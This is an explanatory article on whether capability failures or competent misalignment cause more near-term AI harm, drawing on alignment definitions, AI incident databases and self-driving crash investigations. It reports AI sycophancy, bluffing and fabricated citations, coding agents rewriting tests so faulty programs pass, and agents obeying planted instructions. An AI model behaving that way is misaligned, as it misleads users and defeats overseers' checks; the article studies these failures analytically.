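# Do capability failures or competent misalignment cause more AI harm in the near term?

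## Two ways an AI system can cause harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes harm people without anyone intending it, and this can happen in two ways. A *capability failure* is harm caused by a system's lack of the skill, knowledge or robustness its task needs. For example, a translation program might turn "twice a day" into "every two days" on a medicine label. Everyone involved wanted a correct label, but the program was not good enough to produce one. *Competent misalignment* is harm from a system that skilfully pursues an objective that its developers, its users or the people affected did not want. Suppose a company scores an automated telephone agent on how quickly it closes complaints, and the agent becomes very good at persuading callers that they have no claim. The harm results from what the company rewarded, not from a lack of skill.

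It matters which of the two does more damage between now and about 2030, because the remedies differ. Better data and more training should fix the translation program but would make the telephone agent more persuasive. Misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, belongs to neither category. A fraudster who clones a voice, for example, has a capable tool that does what its user wants.

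### Trying and being able

The distinction in its present form comes largely from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018 defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. The definition concerns only motive. Christiano compared the AI to a human assistant who works as hard as possible for an employer but may still misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a bad side effect. An assistant who buys apples because they think the employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges, is aligned but mistaken. Teaching the assistant more would improve their work without making them more aligned. Christiano told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that a misaligned system is one that is not trying to do what we want.

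Christiano's talk *Current work in AI alignment* (2020) listed misuse alongside misalignment and incompetence. A forum post, *Compiling resources comparing AI misuse, misalignment, and incompetence risk and tractability*, summarizes the three categories. In misalignment, the AI does not try to do what we want; in misuse, it does what a hostile or incompetent person wants; and in incompetence, it tries to do what we want but fails, perhaps because it is unreliable or understands people poorly. Rohin Shah (2019), in *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, broadly endorsed Christiano's emphasis on motive, reasoning that a powerful system with the right motives would hopefully check with people before taking unusual and irreversible steps, so its reliability would matter less. This hope about future systems offers little reassurance about software that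 misreads a scan today and shows no sign of doubt.

Some recent measurements suggest that more skilled AI systems are not always better at sticking to the task. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions, in a command-line terminal. The agents encountered planted instructions, some relevant to the task and some not, and in a substantial share of runs they followed both kinds. In many cases the agent kept to the user's task but also did something extra. GPT-5.5 had the highest task capability in the comparison but comparatively low task alignment, while Claude Opus 4.7's alignment was much closer to its capability.

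"Trying" is the weak point of the definition, as Christiano acknowledged. It is unclear what counts as an intention in an AI system, and a system may not intend to pursue what its training optimised for. Evolution, for example, optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but few people make that their aim.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has put knowledge where Christiano put motive. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and of AI more broadly, into four areas:

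- **Misuse:** a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for instance by giving confident answers that it knows to be wrong and that survive human scrutiny.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would do so. An agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance.
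- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

"Knowing" has a very wide sense here. A system knows the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies in the model or its training and the system could in principle predict it, even if it can't put the reason into words. It counts as knowing if researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect the reason. Shah and colleagues call such reasons intrinsic. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings, as when a system jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. They count that as a mistake, along with an AI system's notorious advice to add glue to pizza so that the cheese sticks, which it gave after taking a sarcastic text seriously. They add that the four areas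 overlap and leave gaps. They set mistakes aside because they think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm.

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish two kinds of harm solely by how competent the system is. They define harms from incompetence as those from systems that are incompetent at some set of tasks, and harms from misdirected competence as those from systems that are highly competent at some set of tasks. Despite the word "misdirected", the second definition requires only that the system be capable. The category is therefore wider than competent misalignment and would include a propagandist's use of a persuasive chatbot.

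They also identify three ideals behind the word "alignment", and argue that progress towards one can set back another. Under *task reliability*, an AI is aligned if it does what its developers want, and misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent ones in any respect. Under *social judiciousness*, it is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable social trends in the setting where people use it. Under *takeover avoidance*, which concerns future systems too capable for people to control, an AI is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable real-world effects. Fears of a takeover always concern competent systems, while social harms can come from either capability failures or competent misalignment.

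### A working test

To classify a harm, we can ask whether a more skilled system with the same objective would have avoided it. If so, the harm was a capability failure. If the harm would have remained or grown, it was competent misalignment. This question is easier to answer from an accident report than questions about the system's motives or knowledge. "Skill" has to include knowledge, information about the situation, and steady performance when conditions change. The objective is whatever the system actually pursues after training, which may differ from what its makers advertise.

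If software whose objective is to flag cancers on mammograms misses a tumour, the miss is a capability failure, because a more capable version would have flagged it. This assumes the training labels were correct. If the developers had trained the software to copy radiologists who tended to overlook such tumours, a more faithful copy would overlook them too.

A social media feed that maximises clicks gives the opposite result. Clicks are a proxy measure, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people care about. If quarrels draw clicks, a more skilled feed will find quarrels that draw more of them. Jha and colleagues use nearly the same case, a recommender that maximises clickthrough while promoting addiction or polarisation. It may succeed completely on task reliability but fail on social judiciousness.

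The flattering chatbot, like the feed, is an example of competent misalignment, because a model with the same objective and a better understanding of people would flatter more convincingly. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this is inaccurate or bad for them. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned liking or disliking it. The model's evaluation agreed with the user 80% of the time. One likely reason is that the people who rated answers during training preferred those that matched their own views. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that was too flattering.

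### Where the test gives no clear answer

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and it cites a case that does not exist. The invented citation looks the same whether the chatbot's objective is to give true answers or to give answers that look good to a grader. Knowing more case law would have prevented the error if the objective was to give true answers, but a chatbot trying to look good to a grader would still invent answers whenever its knowledge ran out.

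Some evidence points to bluffing. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) sampled several answers per question from the model Qwen3-32B and counted a question as solvable if more than half were correct. The model answered questions it could not solve in 20% of cases, and refused questions it could solve in only 3.4%. If the model were misjudging its own knowledge at random, the two error rates should have been closer. Training that favoured answering would explain the imbalance. But so would systematic overconfidence, which is the paper's interpretation, and poor self-knowledge is arguably a lack of skill.

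A model can also become more skilled in general without becoming more honest about what it doesn't know. Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini as models that are better at mathematics but had higher rates of "hallucination" (invented facts) than GPT-4.5 on a test called PersonQA. This evidence is suggestive at best, because skill at mathematics doesn't give a model the knowledge it needs to answer questions about people.

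Researchers classify fabricated output differently. Jha and colleagues treat efforts to reduce hallucination as a remedy for incompetence. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask a person for help, lists fabricating information to complete a task under "alignment". Its description of alignment failures includes a model that knows its output is bad and submits it anyway. An AI judge assigned these labels to more than 3,600 failed runs, so the claim that a model knew its output was bad depends on another model's interpretation of the run's record. Human reviewers spot-checked samples during the method's development.

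Ozy Brennan argues in *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* that many apparently stupid errors come from misalignment. Developers reward a model for certain behaviour, and the model learns whatever the rewards favoured. A guess is sometimes right and earns a reward, while an honest "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model learns to guess even when it could admit that it doesn't know. Brennan says the same of coding agents that rewrite a test suite so that a faulty program passes. They could have left the tests alone, but training rewarded passing them. This is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose.

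Brennan's main illustration is a military drone that shoots a child. The drone might be unable to aim or to interpret what its camera sees. Or it might have learned to shoot people in hats, because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and none of the civilians did. Someone who sees only the dead child might blame bad technology in both cases and expect the next model to be safer. That would be a serious error in the second case, because better aim would make the drone deadlier.

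One could also say that the drone's objective is to shoot soldiers and that it uses hats as a crude way of recognising them. On that description, better recognition would have saved the child, so the death was a capability failure. To choose between the descriptions, investigators would need to find out whether the drone can tell soldiers from civilians. They could probe its internal activity or run new trials in which hats and uniforms no longer go together. If the drone can tell soldiers from civilians but still uses hats to choose targets, the fault is in its objective. If it cannot, there may be no fact about which description is right.

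Some of Brennan's other cases do better on this check. A chatbot that flatters users can clearly also disagree with them. The case of the deleted files is less clear, because Brennan grants that a coding agent might sincerely be trying to do what the user wants without understanding that the user wants to keep the files. By Christiano's definition, such an agent is aligned but incompetent.

Biased decisions are also hard to classify. Shah and colleagues give software that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups as an example of misalignment, because the cause lies inside the model. Jha and colleagues treat biased predictive policing, where a model has learned shallow or biased associations from its data, as a harm from incompetence. The counterfactual test classifies these cases by how the model became biased. If a lending model predicts badly for a minority because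 it saw few such applicants, making it better at predicting repayment helps. But if it learned to reproduce the decisions of prejudiced loan officers, a more skilled model will reproduce them more exactly. Incident reports rarely record how the bias arose.

A reader who commented on Brennan's essay asked why any departure from ideal behaviour, including that of ordinary buggy code, would not then be an alignment failure. The reader valued the concept because it picked out a new kind of failure, in which a machine behaves as if it were hostile, and most of Brennan's examples did not seem to be of that kind. The objection has force because the task-reliability ideal already counts any shortfall from the most competent output as misalignment. Under that usage, capability failure would not be a separate category to compare with competent misalignment.

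*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) suggests separating misalignment from other failures by judging a system against intentions that people fixed beforehand. If a harmful outcome is itself the evidence of misalignment, the paper warns, the word becomes "a catch-all explanation for failure", since an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. By this standard, Brennan's argument needs some sign of a wrong objective other than the bad result, such as a scoring rule that rewarded guesses or proof that the system can do the right thing when the incentive changes. Brennan's account of hallucination meets the standard, at least where the developers are known to have scored answers that way. Without such evidence, calling an error "misaligned" does not explain it. It seems best to treat invented citations as a mixed group and to be suspicious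 of any tally that puts all of them in one category.

### Whose wishes count

The click-maximising feed raises a further difficulty, because its developer may have wanted exactly what it does. Shah and colleagues measure misalignment against the developer's intent, so by their standard a feed that delivers the clicks its developer asked for is not misaligned, however much it harms public life. The harm would more naturally count as structural. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define misalignment as the pursuit of outcomes that conflict with human values "irrespective of developer intentions", which makes the same feed misaligned. Christiano's definition refers to the operator. A feed also has users, and even one user's wishes can conflict, since a person may enjoy the feed each evening and regret it at the end of the month.

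Competent misalignment, as defined at the start, requires only that one of these parties did not want the objective. It therefore includes systems that served their owners well at the expense of the public, which DeepMind's standard would exclude. The choice of standard matters a great deal for feeds and for software that a company uses to cut its costs, but it matters little for a missed tumour, because nobody wanted that outcome.

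An AI system aligned with one party can also endanger others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They discuss future AGI, but a chatbot that faithfully helps its user deceive someone already shows the same tension on a small scale. This kind of harm counts as misuse because a person chose it.

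A company that learns its system is hurting people and leaves it running is hard to classify. Grey and Segerie call this indifference and treat it as an amplifier of other risks rather than a separate cause. Competent misalignment still seems the better label if the company wants the revenue and tolerates the harm, but if harm is the purpose, it is misuse. Telling the two apart may require internal documents that come out only years later, if at all.

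### Four meanings of "larger"

Even with every case sorted, "which causes more harm?" could mean at least four things. It could refer to the number of harmful events, to the total damage they have done, to the worst event that could plausibly happen, or to the expected harm up to 2030. Expected harm is the sum, over all the events that might occur, of each event's probability multiplied by its damage:

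expected harm = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

Capability failures and competent misalignment can easily rank differently on these measures. In an example with invented figures, capability failures cause 50,000 events by 2030 at an average cost of $10,000, and the worst costs $100 million. Competent misalignment causes 500 events at the same average cost, and also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single disaster costing $1 trillion.

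| Meaning of "larger" | Capability failures | Competent misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 50,000 | 500 |
| Total damage, if the disaster does not happen | $500 million | $5 million |
| Worst plausible event | $100 million | $1 trillion |
| Expected harm to 2030 | $500 million | about $1 billion |

Capability failures are a hundred times larger on the first two measures and smaller on the others. The expected harm depends almost entirely on a guess about the probability of the disaster. If that probability were one in ten thousand, competent misalignment would have an expected cost of about $105 million, and capability failures would again have the larger expected cost. Records of past incidents can't establish the probability, because the disaster has not happened.

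An AI system could also cause a disaster by mistake, without being misaligned. Shah and colleagues think this is most plausible in military uses, where competition may push armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks, and in research, where a system might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger.

Each measure has its own weaknesses. The number of events means little without the exposure, or amount of use, such as miles driven or patients seen. If reports double while use triples, the system has become safer per use. Measuring total damage requires a common unit for deaths, lost money and wrongful arrests, and people can reasonably disagree about how to weigh these against each other. Identifying the worst plausible event requires a judgment about what is plausible. Grey and Segerie's severity scale runs from harm to individuals and localities, through catastrophes that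 affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, to existential risks from which humanity could never recover its potential.

Much of the disagreement about capability failure and misalignment is between people using different measures. In the forum post that summarised Christiano's categories, the author guessed that incompetence poses much less existential risk than misalignment or misuse, partly because nobody would use an obviously incompetent AI. Someone counting this year's crashes and misdiagnoses could accept that guess and still find that incompetent systems caused most of the injuries.

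## What AI incident databases show

Several organisations keep public lists of events in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. On one widely used list, capability failures outnumber cases of competent misalignment by at least thirty to one. Capability failures probably are more common among reported events, but the size of the gap is much less certain because it depends on how a language model sorted a few dozen cases.

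### From news story to data point

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit project launched in November 2020. Anyone can submit an event, usually with news reports as evidence, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part for it to qualify. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 additions between May and July 2026, which brought the highest incident number to 1,618.

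Incident counts give every incident equal weight, though incidents differ enormously in size. Incident 1482 is a $13,000 extortion scam in which a cloned voice reportedly impersonated a man's daughter. In Incident 1585, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 people by mistake. In Incident 1546, an earthquake alert system reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people.

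The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* adds labels for cause and severity to the database's reports. It now covers 1,600 incidents, too many for people to read closely, so a language model does the labelling. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the original version worked. In the first step, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms, chose a risk domain and subdomain, and recorded whether the harm was intentional and whether a human or the AI caused it. In the second, it rated the severity of each type of harm. For this step the model received only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the reports had caused errors. The tool also stored a short justification for every label so that people could trace mistakes.

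### Capability failures and misalignment in the counts

Two subdomains in the tracker's "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" domain roughly match the two kinds of harm. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers systems that fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" covers systems that act against ethical standards or what people want, for instance through reward hacking.

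In 2026 the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page covered 988 incidents. Lack of capability or robustness was the largest subdomain, with 253 incidents, or 26%. The page lists only the five largest subdomains, and AI pursuing its own goals is not among them. The domain that contains both subdomains had 261 incidents, which leaves 8 for misalignment and the three other subdomains, dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency and AI welfare. Misalignment therefore accounts for at most 0.8% of the incidents, and capability failures outnumber it by at least about 32 to 1.

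The number of incidents in the other four subdomains is unstable. An earlier copy of the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page listed 270 incidents in the domain, with 252 under lack of capability and 18 in the other four subdomains. By the same reasoning, the minimum ratio was then only 14 to 1. It has since more than doubled, although the number of capability failures rose by only one. The domain shrank while the database grew, so either the model relabelled some incidents or editors removed them.

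Malicious use by people has since overtaken both capability failures and competent misalignment in recorded incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* attributes 426 incidents, or 35%, to malicious actors, including 329 frauds, scams or cases of targeted manipulation. The domain that contains capability failures had 22%, or roughly 270 incidents, which is fewer than the frauds, scams and targeted manipulation alone. In the initiative's most recent overview, malicious actors are still the largest domain and system failures the second largest, and about half of all incidents are intentional.

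According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. The shares attributed to fraud and to intentional harm overall rose every year. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

The share could have fallen just because deepfake scams grew very fast, so the drop doesn't establish that AI became more reliable. Fraud is misuse, so its growth doesn't affect the balance between capability failures and competent misalignment. The number of reported failures may have levelled off, since the domain had 261 of 988 incidents and later only about 270 of 1,200. But the relabelling makes that comparison uncertain, and journalists may have lost interest in ordinary errors.

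### Six ways that harm comes about

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts part of the same database by how each harm came about. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied, then checked those mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents.

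| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build the system to do harm | Misuse |
| AI misuse | Users turn it to harm against the developers' intentions | Misuse |
| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack changes what the system does | Misuse |
| AI failures | The system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased output | Mostly capability failure |
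| Failures of human oversight | The people supervising the system do not catch or overrule its errors | Mostly capability failure |
| Integration harm | A working system has harmful side effects where it is used | Often competent misalignment |

AI failures were by far the most common mechanism and played a part in 89 of the 200 incidents, or 45%. (An incident can have several mechanisms.) The tracker's share is 26%, probably because it has separate categories for biased and false output, which Hoffmann counts as failure. Adding the tracker's 115 incidents of unfair discrimination and 105 of false information to its 253 capability failures brings the total to 48% of its 988 incidents, close to Hoffmann's 45%.

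Oversight failures can increase the harm from an ordinary error. A testing organisation used voice recognition to look for people who had sat English tests on behalf of immigrants to the United Kingdom. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Such a high rate should have raised doubts about the software, but reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled thousands of visas.

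Integration harm comes closest to competent misalignment. Hoffmann gives the example of a Starbucks scheduling program that saved the company money and left its staff with erratic hours. But the match is loose, because the category also includes harms that don't come from a bad objective. Chicago's gunfire detectors, for example, doubled the number of police dispatches of that kind to about 70 a day, which was more work than officers could absorb without responding more slowly to emergency calls.

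Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. He bases this on the many cases that involve specialised, single-purpose software, and does not calculate a correlation coefficient. Simple systems have also been in use for longer, so they have had more chances to appear in the database.

"Capability" in that finding means a model's general power, often measured by the computing power used to train it. This differs from skill at a particular task, since a small program can be very good at its one task and a large model can be bad at a task nobody trained it for. So the finding is compatible with the view that most harm comes from AI systems being bad at their tasks. It does count against regulating only the most powerful models, because such policies would have missed many of the recorded harms.

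### Why the yearly totals are not rates

The database lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It lists 149 for 2023, according to Williams and Scurrell's *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), and fewer than 100 for every year before 2022.

The database does not record how much AI was used each year, so it gives totals rather than rates. Williams and Scurrell call the totals severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only of very serious events. There is little reason to expect the undercount to be the same every year, so the trend in the totals may be unreliable. The totals for past years also change as editors add older cases. For example, one incident numbered in 2026 concerns a wrongful arrest in 2021.

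Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. After reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched back through the local press and found a cluster of Kosovo incidents, which are among the 2026 additions. Those additions also include clusters of self-driving vehicle incidents and older chatbot cases. Atherton warns against treating these clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

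The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that relies less on editors' choices because it collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026. The OECD (2025) observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. A share is more informative than a raw count, but the amount of AI news is a poor proxy for the amount of AI use. A year of heavy coverage of new models would lower the share even if AI were no safer.

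### What the database misses

The choice of database strongly affects what researchers find. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, with 1,143 from the OECD monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI considers the latter's hand-checked records higher quality, but says they skew towards English-language media and high-visibility events.

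The press also prefers sudden events to slow ones. Hoffmann suspects that the database therefore underrepresents integration harm relative to more spectacular misuse. Some harms never become events, such as what students fail to learn when they rely on AI, or the effect of AI companions on people's other relationships. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* shows at most three incidents a year for the whole domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes lost jobs and worse working conditions. The initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* states that its severity scale rates single incidents and so cannot capture harm that builds up across many.

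All this probably makes competent misalignment look rarer than it is. A feed that makes millions of people slightly angrier each day produces no single event for a reporter to cover. But capability failures can stay hidden too. In Arkansas, an algorithm that allocated hours of home care to disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. The errors affected more than 19% of those in the programme, and neither the state agency nor the software's supplier found them until a lawsuit forced them to look. It's hard to say which kind of harm the database undercounts more.

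### How far to trust the labels

Mylius estimated from spot-checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the reports on ten incidents and classified them independently, using the same instructions as the language model. The study measured their agreement on severity with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

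kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers scored 0.31 over 100 ratings (ten types of harm for each incident), which is "fair" on the usual scale. Their disagreement was 69% as large as expected by chance.

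The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on joint labels, which the study used to test eight language models. Several models matched the joint labels on severity, domain and cause at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. On subdomains, the leading models did slightly worse than the reviewers, but the difference is too small to mean much with ten incidents. The comparison also slightly favors the models, because joint labels should contain fewer errors than one person's first attempt.

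The model may therefore be about as good as a person at this task, but people find it hard too. If experts reach only fair agreement on severity, we can't use the tracker to determine which kind of failure has done the most total damage. The test also provides very little evidence about classifying incidents as capability failure or misalignment, because only two of the ten incidents came from the domain that contains both.

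Researchers seem to agree less on what caused an incident than on what harm it did. In Jiao and colleagues' study of incidents involving children, two researchers independently coded a sample of 150. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the way the system had failed. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failures as provisional.

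### Moving incidents between categories

The misalignment subdomain is also narrow in practice. Its definition begins broadly, but its title refers to an AI's "own goals" and its examples are things like deception and seeking power. The model has to choose one subdomain per incident, so it might put incidents that could be competent misalignment elsewhere. For example, a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions might go under exposure to toxic content, which includes harmful advice, or under overreliance. A program that cuts costs at the expense of staff might go under declining job quality.

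A different definition of misalignment can produce almost the opposite result from the same database. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) call a system misaligned if its traits differ from those workers would have preferred for the task. They surveyed 202 workers about their preferences, then had a language model judge whether each incident would still have happened if the system had had the preferred trait. By this standard, misalignment caused 83% of workplace incidents. Workers often wanted a precise system and got a basic one, which is a capability failure under the definitions used for the tracker comparison above.

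The table shows how much the sorting matters. It starts with the 253 capability failures and the upper limit of 8 for misalignment, then moves some of the 253 to misalignment, as if they had really involved proxy measures or sycophancy. The numbers moved are invented. The last two rows add the 105 incidents of false or misleading information, which the tracker keeps in a separate domain. These are probably a mix of honest errors and bluffs, so one row counts them all as capability failures and the other counts them all as misalignment.

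| Assumption | Capability failures | Competent misalignment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tracker's labels | 253 | 8 | 32 to 1 |
| 25 incidents move | 228 | 33 | 7 to 1 |
| 50 incidents move | 203 | 58 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 50 move, and false information counts as capability failure | 308 | 58 | 5 to 1 |
| 50 move, and false information counts as misalignment | 203 | 163 | 1.2 to 1 |

Reclassifying a tenth of the capability failures as misalignment would cut the ratio of capability failures to misalignment cases from 32 to 7, because the misalignment category is so small. With false-information cases excluded, misalignment would become the larger category only if nearly half of the capability failures (123 of 253) were reclassified.

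The database's recent additions suggest that proxy measures and sycophancy are not that common among reported incidents. Of the 148 incidents in Atherton's roundup, 11 concerned chatbots and personal risks such as self-harm, delusion or violence, and 5 concerned pricing, employment and profiling. These 16 are 11% of the roundup, and several of the chatbot cases are misuse, in which people allegedly sought help planning attacks. Even if all 16 were competent misalignment, the same share of the 988 would be only about 107. Most of those would probably come from other subdomains and so add to misalignment without reducing the 253.

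The false-information cases could affect the comparison more. Nobody knows how many of the 105 were bluffs, but if all of them were, only 70 of the capability failures would have to be reclassified as misalignment to produce a tie.

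## Crashes of automated vehicles

Incident databases record harm but not how much people use AI. Road traffic is easier to study, because companies can count the miles their cars drive and human drivers provide a baseline. Investigators have reconstructed two serious crashes in enough detail to show what went wrong in the software, and in both the main problem was a lack of capability. Yet the best-studied driverless taxi service seems to crash less often than people do, which makes the total harm harder to estimate.

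### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which includes a log of how the software classified Herzberg and the path it predicted for her.

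| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
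| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its design made this perception error much worse. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to watch for jaywalkers and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

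The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second in case the alarm was false. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit. In such cases, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow down gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

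Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

The last safeguard was a human operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again one second before it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber, which had stopped sending a second operator in each car and rarely checked what the remaining one was doing.

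Herzberg's death was a capability failure because better software with the same objective would have prevented it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's claim is weak evidence about other crashes, since its engineers had studied this one closely. The one-second delay is harder to classify because it worked as specified. But Uber added it because the software could not reliably tell real hazards from false ones, so the delay can also be traced to limited capability.

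### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis. On 2 October 2023, one of them hit a pedestrian and then dragged her along the road. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together a timeline from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the law firm's clients include Cruise and GM. Koopman recommends assuming that the reports put Cruise in the best possible light, which makes their admissions about the software more believable.

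The woman was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and knocked her into the Cruise car's path, about 21 feet ahead of it. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have missed her if it had braked at that moment. The car sent the command to brake half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. It ran over her and stopped, then began to pull over a twentieth of a second later, dragging her about 20 feet.

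Perception failed before and after the impact. The software lost track of the woman two seconds before the car hit her and identified her only intermittently after that. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact. A side camera showed her lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them. Exponent also found that the car misjudged its own location, as Fox Business reported in *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

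The design errors were in how the car used this information. It had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that could meet, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. Cruise's cars were also designed to pull out of traffic after some kinds of collision without waiting for advice from staff. Koopman suggests that complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking the streets may have encouraged this choice.

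Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but they were too late to help because it was already moving again. Koopman argues that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact, and that Cruise had probably removed its safety drivers too early.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and stated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that its updated software would have kept the car stationary. The update changed how the car detects collisions but not its aim of pulling over safely, so the dragging was also a capability failure.

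Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to the regulator and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. American data on these crashes come from the companies, so such omissions can also make the statistics less accurate.

### The US record to late 2026

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with driver assistance or automated driving systems. Driver assistance steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. An automated driving system is meant to do all the driving, at least on certain roads. In a letter to NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, called this the only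 national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles (IIHS, 2026).

Tesla's driver assistance, sold as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), has been involved in fatal crashes. A long NHTSA investigation of Autopilot, closed in 2024, found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two more, in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on three others.

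Tesla redacted the reasons for the two stops, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software or the driver was at fault. NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for the details most needed to classify a crash: the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for.

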